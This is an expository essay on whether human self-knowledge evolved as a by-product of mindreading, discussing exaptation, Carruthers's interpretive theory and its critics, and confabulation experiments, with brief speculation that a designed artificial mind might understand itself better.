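# Whether Minds Evolved to Understand Themselves, and Whether an Artificial Mind Could Be Built To

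## What self-understanding is, and what it means for a capacity to have evolved for something

Self-understanding is the knowledge a mind has of itself. It includes state knowledge, which is knowing what one currently thinks, wants, feels or perceives, and mechanism knowledge, which is knowing the processes that produce those thoughts and choices. Adult humans have a fair amount of state knowledge and almost no mechanism knowledge. One possible explanation is that natural selection never shaped any part of the mind for self-understanding, so people rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes, chiefly the ability to work out what other people are thinking. If so, an artificial mind might not have this limitation, because it would have a different history.

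Whether any of this is true depends on what counts as self-understanding and what it takes for a capacity to have evolved for one purpose rather than another.

### Kinds of self-understanding

In the best-known test of self-awareness in animals, described by the psychologist Gordon Gallup in 1970, an experimenter marks an animal's body in a place the animal can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the reflection to find the mark. *Evolving Self-Consciousness* (Carruthers, Fletcher and Ritchie, 2012), a draft of the paper published as *The evolution of self-knowledge*, describes the test as a measure of whether an animal notices that the movements it feels itself making match the movements it sees in the mirror. This is knowledge of one's body, and it has little to do with knowing that one has thoughts. Awareness of oneself as someone with a past and a future is much more demanding,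 because it takes the ability to fit present experience into the story of one's life. Between the two lies awareness of one's current judgments, desires, decisions, emotions and experiences. A person can know that they are hungry, or that they have just decided to leave, without fitting this into a life story.

A person can have state knowledge with very little mechanism knowledge. For example, a woman who sees her brother across a crowded station knows at once that it is him. She also knows that she has recognised him, and can say so. But she cannot say which features her visual system used, how it corrected for the bad light and the odd angle, or what it compared the result with. She may mention his beard, but that is a guess about what makes him recognisable, and a friend who knew them both could guess just as well.

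A person can know a fact about themselves without having self-knowledge in the relevant sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) illustrates this with a story from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. Perry knew all along that the shopper was making a mess, but he stopped looking only when he realized that he was that shopper. In state knowledge, the person likewise knows that the thought or feeling is their own.

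Most philosophers have held that state knowledge is special in another way too. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, describes the consensus that people know at least some of their own thoughts with much more certainty than they know anyone else's, and by a route that nobody else could use even in principle. A route that differs in kind from the way people learn about other minds is usually called introspection. Philosophers also use the term "privileged access". In a version that is easier to test, a system has privileged access to itself if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. The woman at the station seems to have no such information about how she recognises faces. Carruthers rejects the consensus even for thoughts, holding that people know their own by applying to themselves the abilities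 they use to interpret others.

Psychologists call those abilities mindreading, which means attributing beliefs, desires, perceptions and intentions to other people. Mindreading requires metarepresentation, the representation of a representation. The thought that it will rain represents the weather, while the thought that Anna believes it will rain represents her belief, which itself represents the weather. Anna's own thought that she believes it will rain has the same structure and uses the same concept of belief, which is one reason to suspect that knowing oneself and knowing others share some mechanisms.

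"Metacognition" has a strict sense and a broader one. Strictly, it means cognition about one's own cognition, as when a student thinks "I haven't understood this page" and reads it again. Many researchers also use the word for any process that supervises another process. A mechanism that slowed an animal down whenever two possible responses competed would count in this broader sense, even if nothing in the animal represented a thought as a thought. So when an animal hesitates because it is unsure, its behavior shows that something regulates its decisions, but doesn't establish whether it knows that it is unsure.

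### Adaptations, exaptations and by-products

To say that a capacity evolved for something is to make a claim about its history, so a capacity can be useful for something it did not evolve for. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, complained that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that selection had built for their present role and for features that are merely useful now. They proposed to keep "adaptation" for the first kind and to call a feature an "exaptation" if it evolved for some other role, or for none, and only later came into its present use.

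Darwin had already described a good case, the open joints between the bones of a young mammal's skull. He concluded that the joints came from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later benefited from them. They look very much like an adaptation for birth because they help the head through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles have them too, and those animals only have to get out of a broken egg.

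Feathers have a more complicated history. Gould and Vrba set out a common hypothesis, without vouching for its truth, that feathers first evolved because they kept an animal warm. They then proved useful for catching insects, and selection favoured larger feathers, spread along the arms, that did this better. In this sequence, the basic feather was an adaptation for warmth and an exaptation for hunting, while its enlargement was an adaptation for hunting. The feathered arm then became an exaptation for flight. The black heron of Africa now also spreads its wings, which evolved for flight, over shallow water to make a patch of shade in which it can see fish.

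Each new use made further selection possible. Once feathers helped animals to fly, selection could favour feathers that were better for flying. Gould and Vrba call such refinements secondary adaptations. Self-knowledge might have developed in a similar way. An ability to read other minds might have turned inward more or less by accident and then, because self-knowledge proved useful, been selected for doing that job well. A capacity that first evolved for one use can still work well in another, as feathers do in flight even though they began as insulation.

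A by-product is a trait that exists because it comes with another trait that selection favoured. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) gives the whiteness of bones as an example. Selection presumably favoured calcium because it made bones strong, and the colour came with it. Some by-products later become useful, and these are called exaptations.

A trait's usefulness today is weak evidence about its origins. In *Sex and Death*, a philosophy of biology textbook, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) distinguish being adaptive from being an adaptation. By their account, the human appendix is an adaptation because selection favoured it when our ancestors needed help digesting cellulose, though it is no longer useful. Reading is highly adaptive in modern societies but is almost certainly a side effect of older abilities. Even if knowing one's own mind is as useful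 as reading, that would not establish that selection ever favoured it.

### Telling an exaptation from an adaptation

The most direct evidence is the order in which a trait and its use appeared. Gould and Vrba said that finding a small running dinosaur, ancestral to birds and covered in feathers, would decide the case of feathers. According to the Natural History Museum, palaeontologists found the first fossil feathers on extinct dinosaurs in the 1990s and have since identified dozens of feathered species, mostly meat-eating relatives of birds. Xu and Barrett (2025), in *The origin and early evolution of feathers*, conclude from such fossils that feathers appeared before either birds or flight. The earliest known feathers in the meat-eating line were simple filaments, which most likely served for insulation, camouflage or display. Researchers still disagree about whether feathers go back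 some 245 million years, to a common ancestor of dinosaurs and pterosaurs, or arose later among the meat-eaters, but both views place them before bird flight.

Thoughts do not fossilise, so researchers need less direct evidence of what a psychological capacity evolved for. One kind is comparison between species. If a trait also appears in animals that have no use for its supposed function, it probably did not evolve for that function, as in Darwin's argument about skulls. Another kind is how well a trait fits a task. Buss and colleagues judge this by criteria from the biologist George Williams: complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality. The more closely a trait's features suit one problem, the less likely the trait is to have arisen by chance or as a side effect. An exaptation, by contrast, may keep features that make sense only for an earlier function. Feathers,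 for example, hold heat, which does not help a bird fly.

Mental machinery that reliably produced self-knowledge and did nothing else would suggest that it evolved for that purpose. If people misjudge themselves in the same ways, and for the same reasons, as they misjudge others, that would suggest that self-knowledge borrows machinery that evolved for understanding other people.

Calling a trait an exaptation requires more than showing that adaptation fails to explain it. Buss and colleagues say that someone who claims religion is an exaptation would have to specify the original trait, the process that co-opted it, and the biological function, if any, that it then acquired.

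Even a well-specified hypothesis about what a trait evolved for can be hard to confirm, as the spotted hyena shows. Females of this species have an enlarged clitoris that looks like a penis, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk inferred that the organ had evolved for the greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed instead that selection favoured large, dominant females with high levels of androgens (male sex hormones), that the hormones enlarged the clitoris as a side effect, and that the greeting made use of it afterwards. Measurements that Racey and Skinner reported in 1979 fit this history. Female spotted hyenas had as much androgen in their blood as males, whereas females of two related species, which lack both the dominance and the unusual anatomy, had much less than males. But Gould and Vrba concede that the measurements also fit the opposite history, though they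 find it a little forced. Selection for the greeting organ could have raised androgen levels, with size and dominance following as by-products. An association between two traits, whether in hyenas or between mindreading and self-knowledge, does not by itself show which of them selection acted on.

Some philosophers doubt that the distinction matters much. Daniel Dennett, whom Buss and colleagues quote, objected that every adaptation grew out of an earlier structure with another use or no use, so every adaptation is an exaptation if one goes back far enough. Sterelny and Griffiths see no reason to privilege a trait's first use. They count a trait as an adaptation for every purpose that helps explain why it still exists, and flight helps explain why there are so many feathers today as much as warmth does. Buss and colleagues answer Dennett that the difference, even if it is one of degree, still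 helps explain a trait's stranger features. That seems right, but Sterelny and Griffiths's approach is more useful for self-knowledge. The original function of mindreading matters less than whether knowing oneself ever made enough difference to survival and reproduction for selection to preserve or improve it.

Gould and Vrba thought that most of what the human brain now does to help people survive is exaptation, because such a complex organ can work in countless ways unrelated to the pressures that built it. Buss and colleagues replied with a list of thirty findings about human beings that researchers had reached by thinking about adaptation, and said they could not find one that came from thinking about exaptation. This is a fair argument that adaptation had been the more fruitful idea by 1998, but it doesn't show whether any given capacity is an adaptation or an exaptation.

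### Re-use within a lifetime

Re-use can also happen within a single lifetime. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) point out in *The reading brain* that writing is about 5,000 years old and that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years. The circuits that people read with therefore cannot have evolved for reading. Dehaene and Cohen (2011), in *The unique role of the visual word form area in reading*, explain the skill by what they call neuronal recycling, in which a child who learns to read retunes part of a region of visual cortex that evolved for recognising objects and faces, with no change to the child's genes. The outcome resembles exaptation, but it comes from teaching and practice, and every new reader has to repeat the process.

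The evidence for recycling is fairly detailed. Reading activates the same spot in the left hemisphere, to within a few millimetres, whether the script is alphabetic, Japanese or Chinese. The spot overlaps with cortex that is especially sensitive to junctions where lines meet in a T, an L or a Y. In ordinary vision, these junctions reveal the shapes of objects and which object is in front. Deleting them makes both words and drawings harder to recognise. The world's writing systems all use the same set of junctions, with frequencies that match those in natural scenes, so it looks as though scripts have changed to suit the brain. Traces of the older function also remain. The visual system treats a picture and its mirror image as the same thing, which works for objects but makes it hard to tell b from d, so readers have to unlearn the habit for letters.

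Ghuman and colleagues emphasize wiring more. They propose that the region already had connections suited to linking sights with sounds and names, as lip-reading and naming objects require, and that reading uses these connections. Like Dehaene and Cohen, they think learners re-use something, but the two groups disagree about what it is.

Reading is a second case in which people don't know the mechanism behind their own ability. Dehaene and Cohen report that this region responds more strongly to a meaningless string of letters the more often its letter pairs occur in the reader's language. So fluent readers have detailed statistical knowledge of spelling that they have never consciously consulted and could not state.

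Buss and colleagues reserve the word "exaptation" for cases in which a trait's new use has a biological function, as when natural selection co-opted feathers for flight. They would not call reading an exaptation, because people with existing motives put their eyes and brains to that use themselves, just as they used their hands for tennis. Self-knowledge could have arisen in either way. Natural selection may have redirected mindreading towards the self, or each child may learn to redirect it, as each child learns to read. Carruthers and colleagues assume that self-knowledge rests on some distinct adaptation in addition to general learning. They admit that this assumption is controversial, and they find the alternative implausible but do not argue against it.

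### Functions with and without a designer

Talk of what a trait is "for" sounds odd when nobody planned the trait. The orthodox answer in the philosophy of biology, which Sterelny and Griffiths call the etiological theory, is that a trait's functions are the effects for which selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, and only the pumping explains why animals have them. On this theory a trait can have a function that it is in no position to perform: a polar bear's coat is for camouflage even against the grey concrete of a zoo. A brand-new trait, on the other hand, has no function at all. Suppose a bacterium picks up DNA that lets it make a protein conferring resistance to some antibiotic, for the first time in the history of life. Resistance becomes the protein's function only once selection has favoured bacteria that have it. (The main rival theory looks to the present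 instead, and identifies a trait's functions with whatever it now contributes to survival and reproduction.)

Artefacts, by contrast, get their functions from their designers. In Buss and colleagues' comparison, the bulb in a reading lamp is for producing light because someone designed it to, and its heat is a by-product. The first bulb had that function before anyone switched it on. Selection works only with variants that happen to exist, and each intermediate form has to do better than the one before it, so a better design can stay out of reach because the path to it runs through worse ones. A designer can start from scratch, add a part for a need that has not yet arisen, and work through prototypes that perform badly.

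A designer's intention determines what a part is for, but not whether it works. Someone who sets out to build a machine that understands itself has made self-understanding one of its functions, but still has to find a mechanism that performs it. The contrast between selection and design becomes less clear when the builder trains a network instead of designing its parts.

### The argument in four premises

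Four premises make up the evolutionary explanation of people's limited self-understanding and the hope it raises for artificial minds. The third and fourth are also conclusions.

1. Self-knowledge uses capacities that selection built for other work, above all mindreading. The main rival view is that self-knowledge evolved to supervise and control one's own thinking.

2. Selection had little reason to make self-knowledge accurate or deep. This needs support of its own, because secondary selection can improve a borrowed capacity, as it did with feathers.

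3. So human self-understanding is partial and often wrong. Experiments can test this directly, but confirming it would not confirm the two premises above, since a limit on every possible mind would leave people just as ignorant of themselves.

4. A designed mind need not share this history, so it might understand itself better. How much better depends on how far the human shortfall comes from evolutionary history and how far from constraints that any mind would face.

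## The argument that self-knowledge is a by-product of understanding other people

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has argued at length that people know their own minds by turning mindreading on themselves. He makes one claim about mechanism and one about history, and either could be true without the other. The first is that people know their own beliefs and decisions through interpretation, inferring them from evidence much as they infer other people's. The second is that this ability evolved for dealing with others, and that self-knowledge came with it and required little more.

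### Four models

*How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) compares four accounts of how self-knowledge is related to mindreading. Carruthers's own account is the only one of the four on which people cannot introspect their propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it will rain or intending to leave at six.

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich think that one mechanism works out what other people think and a separate, much simpler one detects a person's own thoughts. This second "monitoring mechanism" copies a belief, such as "the shop is shut", puts the copy after "I believe that", and stores the result as a new belief. It does this without evidence about behaviour or a theory of how minds work. But Nichols and Stich think people still need the knowledge of psychology that they apply to others to explain where their own beliefs came from or predict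 what those beliefs will lead to.

A second possibility is that one mechanism represents both our own mental states and other people's, but has two modes of access: it gets information about other people through the senses and about ourselves through an inner route. The psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé proposed that autism affects awareness of one's own mind as well as other minds. That would fit this model, but it would also fit Carruthers's.

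In Alvin Goldman's simulation theory, mindreading depends on self-knowledge. Suppose someone wants to predict whether a friend who has missed the last train will walk home or take a taxi. They imagine being as tired and short of money as the friend, let their own decision-making run on these pretend inputs, and notice what they decide. Then they attribute that decision to the friend. Noticing the decision takes introspection, so people must be able to recognise their own decisions before they can recognise anyone else's.

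Carruthers reverses this order, so that mindreading comes first and self-knowledge depends on it. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik had already defended a similar view, that children build a theory of how minds work and apply it to themselves and others alike. Gopnik pointed to children who are shown a sweets box that turns out to hold something else. Those too young to see that another child will expect sweets also tend to deny that they expected sweets themselves. Carruthers doubts that childhood development can settle the matter. The fact that both abilities appear at about the same age is indeed weak evidence that one mechanism produces them, because two separate mechanisms might both require the concept of a false belief.

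The models differ most clearly in the breakdowns they allow.

| Model | Could someone read other minds but not know their own? | Could someone know their own mind but not read others? |
|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | Yes | Yes |
| One mechanism, two modes of access | Yes, if the inner route fails | No, because damage to the shared system harms both |
| Self-knowledge first | No | Yes, if the ability to simulate others fails |
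| Mindreading first | No | No |

Researchers have cited schizophrenia as an example of the first kind of breakdown and autism as an example of the second, but Carruthers disputes both. Real patients are unlikely to fit the table neatly. For example, even if mindreading comes first, a person who lost inner speech and imagery would have less evidence about their own thoughts but just as much about other people's.

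Nichols, Stich and Goldman accept that people sometimes interpret themselves. They have to, because experiments have found people sincerely reporting thoughts that they almost certainly never had. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, calls them dual-method theorists, since they hold that people sometimes introspect and sometimes interpret. He objects that nobody has given a principled account of when people do which. Georges Rey, his colleague at Maryland, replied that none is needed, because people also overlook things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere, and nobody concludes that they cannot see. This is a reasonable defence of the possibility of introspection, but it makes the theory hard to test, since any error could be put down to inattention. Rey concedes that nobody has yet shown that inattention caused the errors.

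### How self-interpretation works

In Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access theory, the mindreading system has access only to sensory information, which it has to interpret.

The theory borrows the idea of global broadcast from the psychologist Bernard Baars. The brain processes far more sensory information than anyone notices, but whatever attention selects becomes available to many systems at once, including those that form memories, produce emotions, plan actions and construct speech. The sound of a bicycle bell can make a pedestrian jump, step aside and complain, because several systems receive it.

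The mindreading system is one of the systems that receive the brain's broadcasts, because it needs information about other people's faces, movements and words to work out what they want. The brain also broadcasts visual images and inner speech, the silent sentences that many people notice when they think, because it produces them with much of the machinery it uses for seeing and hearing. A system that evolved to interpret other people's speech therefore also receives the person's own inner speech. It does not receive the person's beliefs and decisions, and has to infer them.

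Suppose a man decides over breakfast to ring his sister. He does not perceive the processes that produce the decision. His mindreading system receives an image of her face, the silent words "must ring Jo", a slight pang of guilt, and the sight of his hand moving towards the phone. From these it infers that he has decided to ring her. The words alone would not be enough, since they could equally express a worry or a good intention he will soon forget. The system uses the context to choose between these readings, so quickly that he is unaware of interpreting anything. If he had spoken the words aloud, his wife could have reached the same conclusion in much the same way, but from less evidence.

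So the man has evidence that his wife lacks, but no special method for using it. Carruthers says that this extra evidence is the only difference between knowing oneself and knowing others.

Carruthers makes an exception for perceptions and images, which he accepts that people can introspect because the mindreading system receives them directly. To judge that he is picturing his sister's face, the man needs only to classify an image that the system already has. Some critics, following the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, reject this exception. They hold that classifying a state as an experience already means applying a theory of the mind to oneself, so all self-knowledge is interpretive, including knowledge of what one sees.

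An odd consequence of the theory, Carruthers argues, is that when people silently say "I'll go tomorrow", the sentence is a conscious event but not the decision they usually take it to be. A decision settles what a person will do, whereas the sentence leads to action only with help from other states that operate unconsciously, such as the belief that one has now decided and a desire to do what one has decided. Carruthers concludes that there are hardly any conscious propositional attitudes and no conscious agency. This follows fairly directly from the premises, so anyone who finds it incredible has a reason to re-examine them.

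### "1066, I believe"

Carruthers's account of how people report their beliefs puts the steps in a different order from the one that seems natural. If someone is asked "When was the Battle of Hastings?" and answers "1066, I believe", it is natural to suppose that they looked inward, found a belief and described it, without interpreting anything.

The question prompts a search of memory for facts about the battle, which returns a date. The language system turns the date into a sentence, and adds "I believe" because the speaker is not quite certain or wants to be polite. According to Carruthers, the speaker has so far needed a belief about 1066 but no belief about their own beliefs. They come to know that they believe the battle took place in 1066 after they speak, when they hear their own words and their mindreading system interprets them as it would anyone else's.

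This explains how people can be quick and nearly always right about what they believe without introspecting. It also explains their mistakes. If something other than a stored belief shapes the sentence, such as a wish to feel better about themselves, they will hear the sentence, take it at face value and form a false belief about their own mind.

### The evolutionary argument

The argument that self-knowledge is a by-product starts from social life. Human ancestors depended on one another, so those who could tell what others wanted, knew and intended had an advantage. Carruthers and colleagues do not say whether competition or cooperation mattered more. The well-known "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis is based on the benefits of outwitting rivals, while other hypotheses are based on shared childcare and learning from the group. Either competition or cooperation would have favoured a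 mindreading system with concepts such as belief and desire.

The next premise is that introspecting attitudes would take extra energy. A brain would need connections carrying information from the systems that form beliefs and make decisions to the system that represents them, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain accounts for about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but roughly a fifth of the body's energy use at rest. The anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler, whom Carruthers cites, based their "expensive tissue" hypothesis on this kind of energy demand. The connections would therefore be unlikely to evolve and persist unless they brought some benefit of their own.

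Turning mindreading inward needs no such benefit. The mindreading system already has the concepts, and broadcast already supplies it with images, inner speech and the sight of the person's own behaviour. It only has to apply the concepts to that person. If that is enough to explain the self-knowledge people have, there is no reason to suppose that selection also produced an inner channel.

The premise about the resources a brain needs is weaker than it looks. We can't infer much about what one connection needs from what the whole brain needs, and the monitoring mechanism that Nichols and Stich describe is about as simple as a mental mechanism could be. A connection also doesn't need its own selective reason. As Gould and Vrba argued about the joints in the skull, a link between two systems might exist because of how brains grow and turn out to be useful later. Self-knowledge also has plausible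 benefits. Someone who knows that they have decided to leave at dawn can tell their companions, and someone who knows that their plan rests on a rumour can check it. The premise does put the burden of proof on those who believe in an inner channel, but it doesn't rule one out.

Mindreading does not seem to require an inner channel, because using a belief is different from representing that one has it. To predict what a neighbour will do when it rains, people rely on their own beliefs about rain, roofs and washing lines, so the mindreading system must be able to draw on those beliefs. But it could retrieve from memory that rain soaks washing without representing this as something the person believes.

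Carruthers allows that selection may have improved self-knowledge later, which would make it a secondary adaptation, like the refinement of feathers for flight. The accuracy of self-knowledge depends more on how much selection improved it than on how it began, and the cost premise gives no evidence about the extent of that improvement.

### First-person and third-person origins

In 2012 Carruthers and colleagues separated the question of how self-knowledge evolved from the question of how it works. They compared the by-product view, which they call a third-person account, with its main rival, a first-person account in which self-knowledge evolved for managing one's own thinking.

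They chose to test a deliberately modest first-person account. It proposes only that selection gave animals a small stock of innate knowledge about their own minds, including basic concepts such as thinking and wanting and some simple principles for predicting what would happen if they intervened in their own thinking. The account includes no inner sense or special channel to a person's own beliefs and decisions. The systems that used this innate knowledge would work with the same broadcast perceptions and images as every other system. The account also treats self-knowledge and mindreading as independent, so it does not have to explain how people understand one another.

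Carruthers and colleagues point out that this account is compatible with interpretive sensory access. People might know their thoughts only by interpreting sensory evidence, and yet have evolved to do so in order to manage their own thinking. So even strong evidence of self-interpretation would not by itself show that self-knowledge is a by-product of understanding others. Showing that would require evidence that the system was used to understand others first, or that it has features that make sense only for social life.

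They also argue that if even the modest account fails, every other existing first-person account does too, because the others assume more. This is right only if the evidence counts against something all the accounts share. If self-knowledge and mindreading turned out to depend on the same machinery, for example, that would count against the modest account, on which the two are independent. But Goldman could accept it, since he thinks mindreading is built on self-knowledge. Evidence that no animal monitors its own thinking, or that humans are bad at it, would count against every first-person account, because they all hold that the capacity for self-knowledge evolved for self-monitoring.

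Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, press the point about humans. If the ability to monitor one's own thinking were old enough for monkeys to share it, people ought to be good at it. Instead, their judgments about their own learning and knowledge are at best weakly accurate. These skills appear late in childhood, differ between cultures, and seem to depend on teaching and on strategies that individuals invent for themselves. Mindreading, they say, appears in infancy and develops in much the same way everywhere. (The infant findings are contested, because other laboratories have had trouble reproducing some of them.)

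An old adaptation can stay unchanged, but Carruthers and Williams argue that this is unlikely here because humans depend so heavily on learning. Selection would have strongly favored making any inherited ability to improve one's own learning faster and more reliable. They consider a parallel with arithmetic, which is also slow to develop and dependent on teaching, although many animals have a rough sense of number. But exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, so selection has had little time to improve it, whereas people have always needed to learn from others.

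This argument also applies to Carruthers and Williams's own view. If better self-monitoring was so valuable to people who lived by learning, selection should also have improved the kind that relies on mindreading, once mindreading had evolved. Carruthers and Williams could answer that mindreading is much more recent than monkeys, so selection had less time to work. If that answer fails, the fact that human metacognition is poor suggests that the pressure to improve it was weak, in which case an ancient ability could have stayed poor too.

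### Knowing one's mind while sitting still

Goldman raises the most intuitive objection. A person can sit still and silent and know perfectly well what they have just decided. If self-knowledge comes from interpreting behaviour, this person seems to have no behaviour to interpret.

Carruthers answers that the mindreading system has plenty to interpret even when someone sits still, because it receives the person's visual images, inner speech, feelings and imagined movements. The objection works against behaviourists, who can appeal only to outward behaviour, but the interpretive theory was never limited to that.

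Rey developed a version of the case that is harder to answer. He imagines lying awake at three in the morning with an ache in his leg, an itch in his ear, an advertising jingle and pictures of Paris in his head, and a sudden memory of a trivial encounter with a neighbour. He could be confident that he was looking forward to Paris, resented the neighbour and wanted the jingle to stop, yet he doubts that anyone could work this out from the sensations alone. People usually interpret behaviour by asking what purpose it serves, and a stream of images like this seldom serves one.

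He proposes instead that the mind tags the outputs of its processes, as a computer marks one file as a document and another as a photograph. A representation of Paris tagged as a desire would differ from the same representation tagged as a memory, and people could use the tags to tell which attitude they had. This would need less new machinery than it might seem, because a mind has to treat its desires differently from its beliefs anyway. But something would still have to make the tags available to the system that represents mental states, and Carruthers thinks there was no selection pressure for that connection.

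Rey's case suggests a way to test whether people rely on sensory evidence and context to know their own thoughts. If they do, they should be worse at reporting those thoughts when lying in the dark than when they are up and about, because they have less to interpret. Rey knew of no studies that had measured this, and pointed out that people often act later in ways that support what they thought they felt, as when someone pays a bill after a pang of guilt about it. He also asked for a demonstration that sensory evidence would generally be enough to work out what someone is thinking. Vision scientists faced a similar problem in explaining how flat images on the retina yield a three-dimensional scene, and solved part of it by proving that an object's shape can be recovered from its motion. Nobody has shown anything comparable about how resentment could be recovered from an image of a neighbour.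 Until someone does, Carruthers's answer to the case of the person sitting still is plausible but incomplete.

### Looking outward to find a belief

The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people who are asked whether they think there will be a third world war consider the same things they would if asked whether there will be one, rather than examining their own minds. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because people answer a question about the belief by considering its subject. This looks like a problem for Carruthers, because the procedure involves no interpretation and works only for oneself, since thinking about the likelihood of war will not tell anyone what their neighbour believes.

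Jordi Fernández made a similar point. He knows that he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, and that fewer than 100 million people live in Andorra, though he has never done anything from which he could infer that he holds either belief. He might know by silently saying "there are no clowns on Jupiter" and then interpreting the sentence, but he worries that this is just inner sense under another name.

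Carruthers largely agrees with Evans about how people answer when asked what they believe. As with the Battle of Hastings, the question prompts memory to supply or work out an answer, which the speaker then states, with or without "I believe". But he denies that the speaker has self-knowledge before producing and understanding the sentence. Someone who thinks about Jupiter arrives at a statement about Jupiter, and learns that they believe it by interpreting that statement.

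This is a good reply as far as belief goes, but it means accepting a real asymmetry, since people can put a question to their own memory and hear the result but cannot do that with anyone else's. Whether to call this privileged access is partly a matter of definition, because the evidence is private but, on Carruthers's view, people interpret it with the same ability they use to understand others.

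Fernández's other example is harder for Carruthers to explain. Fernández knows that he believes neither that the number of stars is even nor that it is odd. He has suspended judgment, so he presumably says neither thing to himself and has no sentence to interpret. Carruthers's reply does not address this example. He might say that the search of memory fails, that the failure prompts a feeling of blankness or the words "no idea", and that people interpret these. Transparency does not obviously explain the case either, since thinking about the stars does not reveal whether their number is even or odd. Nor does it extend easily to desires, because thinking about whether a holiday would be good is not quite the same as finding out whether one wants it.

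### How accurate self-knowledge has to be

People are usually right about what they think. They say they want coffee, for example, and then drink it. Carruthers accepts this but argues that it doesn't show they have direct access to their thoughts. Vision is also reliable, and it depends on a great deal of unconscious processing. According to Rey, Carruthers explains the reliability of self-knowledge mainly by the amount of evidence people have, because they spend their whole lives in their own company and have images and inner speech that nobody else can observe.

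Fernández argued that interpretation could not be reliable unless people had some other access to their beliefs. To treat the silent sentence "fees should not go up" as a sign of what he believes, a person would need to know that his inner speech usually matches his beliefs, and he could learn that only by checking it against beliefs he knew about in some other way. Carruthers answers by comparing this with understanding other people, since listeners do not check a speaker's record before taking a remark as sincere. The mindreading and language systems produce an interpretation, and if the process is generally reliable, the resulting belief counts as knowledge. This reply depends on the view that knowledge can rest on a reliable process the knower has never verified, which many but not all philosophers accept.

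Fernández and Carruthers also disagreed about what would make self-knowledge authoritative. Fernández thought it would be enough for people to be right about themselves more often than about others. Carruthers found this far too weak, because nobody would call people authorities on themselves for being right 25 per cent of the time about their own thoughts and 20 per cent about other people's, or even 80 and 75 per cent. He denies the stronger claim that others normally cannot correct what people say about their own thoughts. He regards it as an open empirical question whether people are somewhat better judges of themselves than of others. The theory therefore predicts that when self-knowledge fails, it will fail in the ways that interpretation fails, but it does not predict that self-knowledge is poor.

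### What has changed since 2009

In *Mindreading underlies metacognition* (2009), his response to the first round of commentaries, Carruthers again argued for his central claim that people reach their own attitudes by interpretation and not by introspection. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, writes that Carruthers claims two advantages for the theory, that it leaves few existing discoveries unexplained and that it makes new predictions. Carruthers and Williams report that one such prediction came true: autistic adults, who had more difficulty than others with mindreading, were also worse at judging how confident they were, though they did just as well on a task modelled on those given to monkeys.

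His view of simpler kinds of self-monitoring has shifted. In 2019 he and Williams explained the monkeys' behaviour entirely by how the animals assessed risks and by their curiosity about the world, without supposing that they represented their own minds. He has since distinguished metacognition that uses a model of the mind, however simplified, from metacognition that represents some state of the mind without such a model. He still denies that the experiments show animals doing the first, but now accepts that animals do some of the second. For instance, an animal deciding how much mental effort to make relies on a signal of how heavily its mental resources are already engaged. A failed search of memory likewise produces a signal that something is unknown.

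This narrows the by-product argument. Selection has evidently built some channels that carry information about the mind's own workings, so the resources needed for inner wiring cannot have ruled them all out. Carruthers can still say that these channels carry only crude signals, such as how hard a task is or whether a search has failed. An effort signal can make an animal give up on a problem, but the animal cannot learn from it what it believes, or that it believes anything.

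## Evidence that people misread their own minds, and its limits

If people learn their own beliefs and decisions by interpreting evidence, misleading evidence should sometimes make them wrong about themselves without their noticing. Psychologists call the result confabulation, a false account of one's own mind that a person gives without realizing it is made up. Researchers have found plenty of it, but most of the well-known cases concern why someone did something, and believers in introspection can accept that people get this wrong. Only evidence that people are wrong about what they currently think, want or have decided would challenge their view.

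### Mistakes about causes and mistakes about states

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people only the left half can speak. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" where only the right half of one such patient's brain would receive it. The patient got up and began to leave. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, the patient said he was going to get a Coke. The left half of his brain, which produced the answer, had no information about the instruction.

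This looks like a mistake about a mental state, because the patient reported an intention that he probably did not have when he stood up. But he may have formed it by the time he spoke, in which case he was right about his present intention and wrong only about why he had stood. Also, if people have an inner route to their own decisions, the surgery may have cut it, so the case is weak evidence about people whose brains are intact. The stronger evidence is that the patient did not seem to know he was guessing, when he could have said that he had no idea why he had stood up.

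In an experiment described in *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row at a bargain store and asked 52 shoppers which pair was the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by the knit, the sheerness or the workmanship. None mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

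The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, but nothing suggests that they were wrong about which pair they preferred or about having judged it the sheerest. Position may even have affected their choice through that judgment, if people looked along the row from left to right and the last pair they handled seemed slightly better than the one before. Nisbett and Wilson thought people know a good deal about their current sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans. They denied only that people can observe the processes behind their judgments, which is a claim about mechanism knowledge.

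Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) asked volunteers to wait for a click, then choose whether to extend their left or right index finger. The click came from a magnetic coil, which on some trials sent a pulse into the motor cortex on one side of the brain. The pulse made people more likely to move the finger on the opposite side, but only when they responded quickly, mostly within 200 milliseconds. They still felt they had chosen freely.

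It is unclear what the volunteers got wrong. The pulse may have influenced their decision, in which case they reported the decision correctly but missed one of its causes. Or it may have selected the movement before they had decided anything, so that they reported a decision that never took place. The speed of the biased responses slightly favours the second explanation, since 200 milliseconds is very little time to hear a click and choose. But the experimenters had no way to detect a decision independently of the volunteers' reports.

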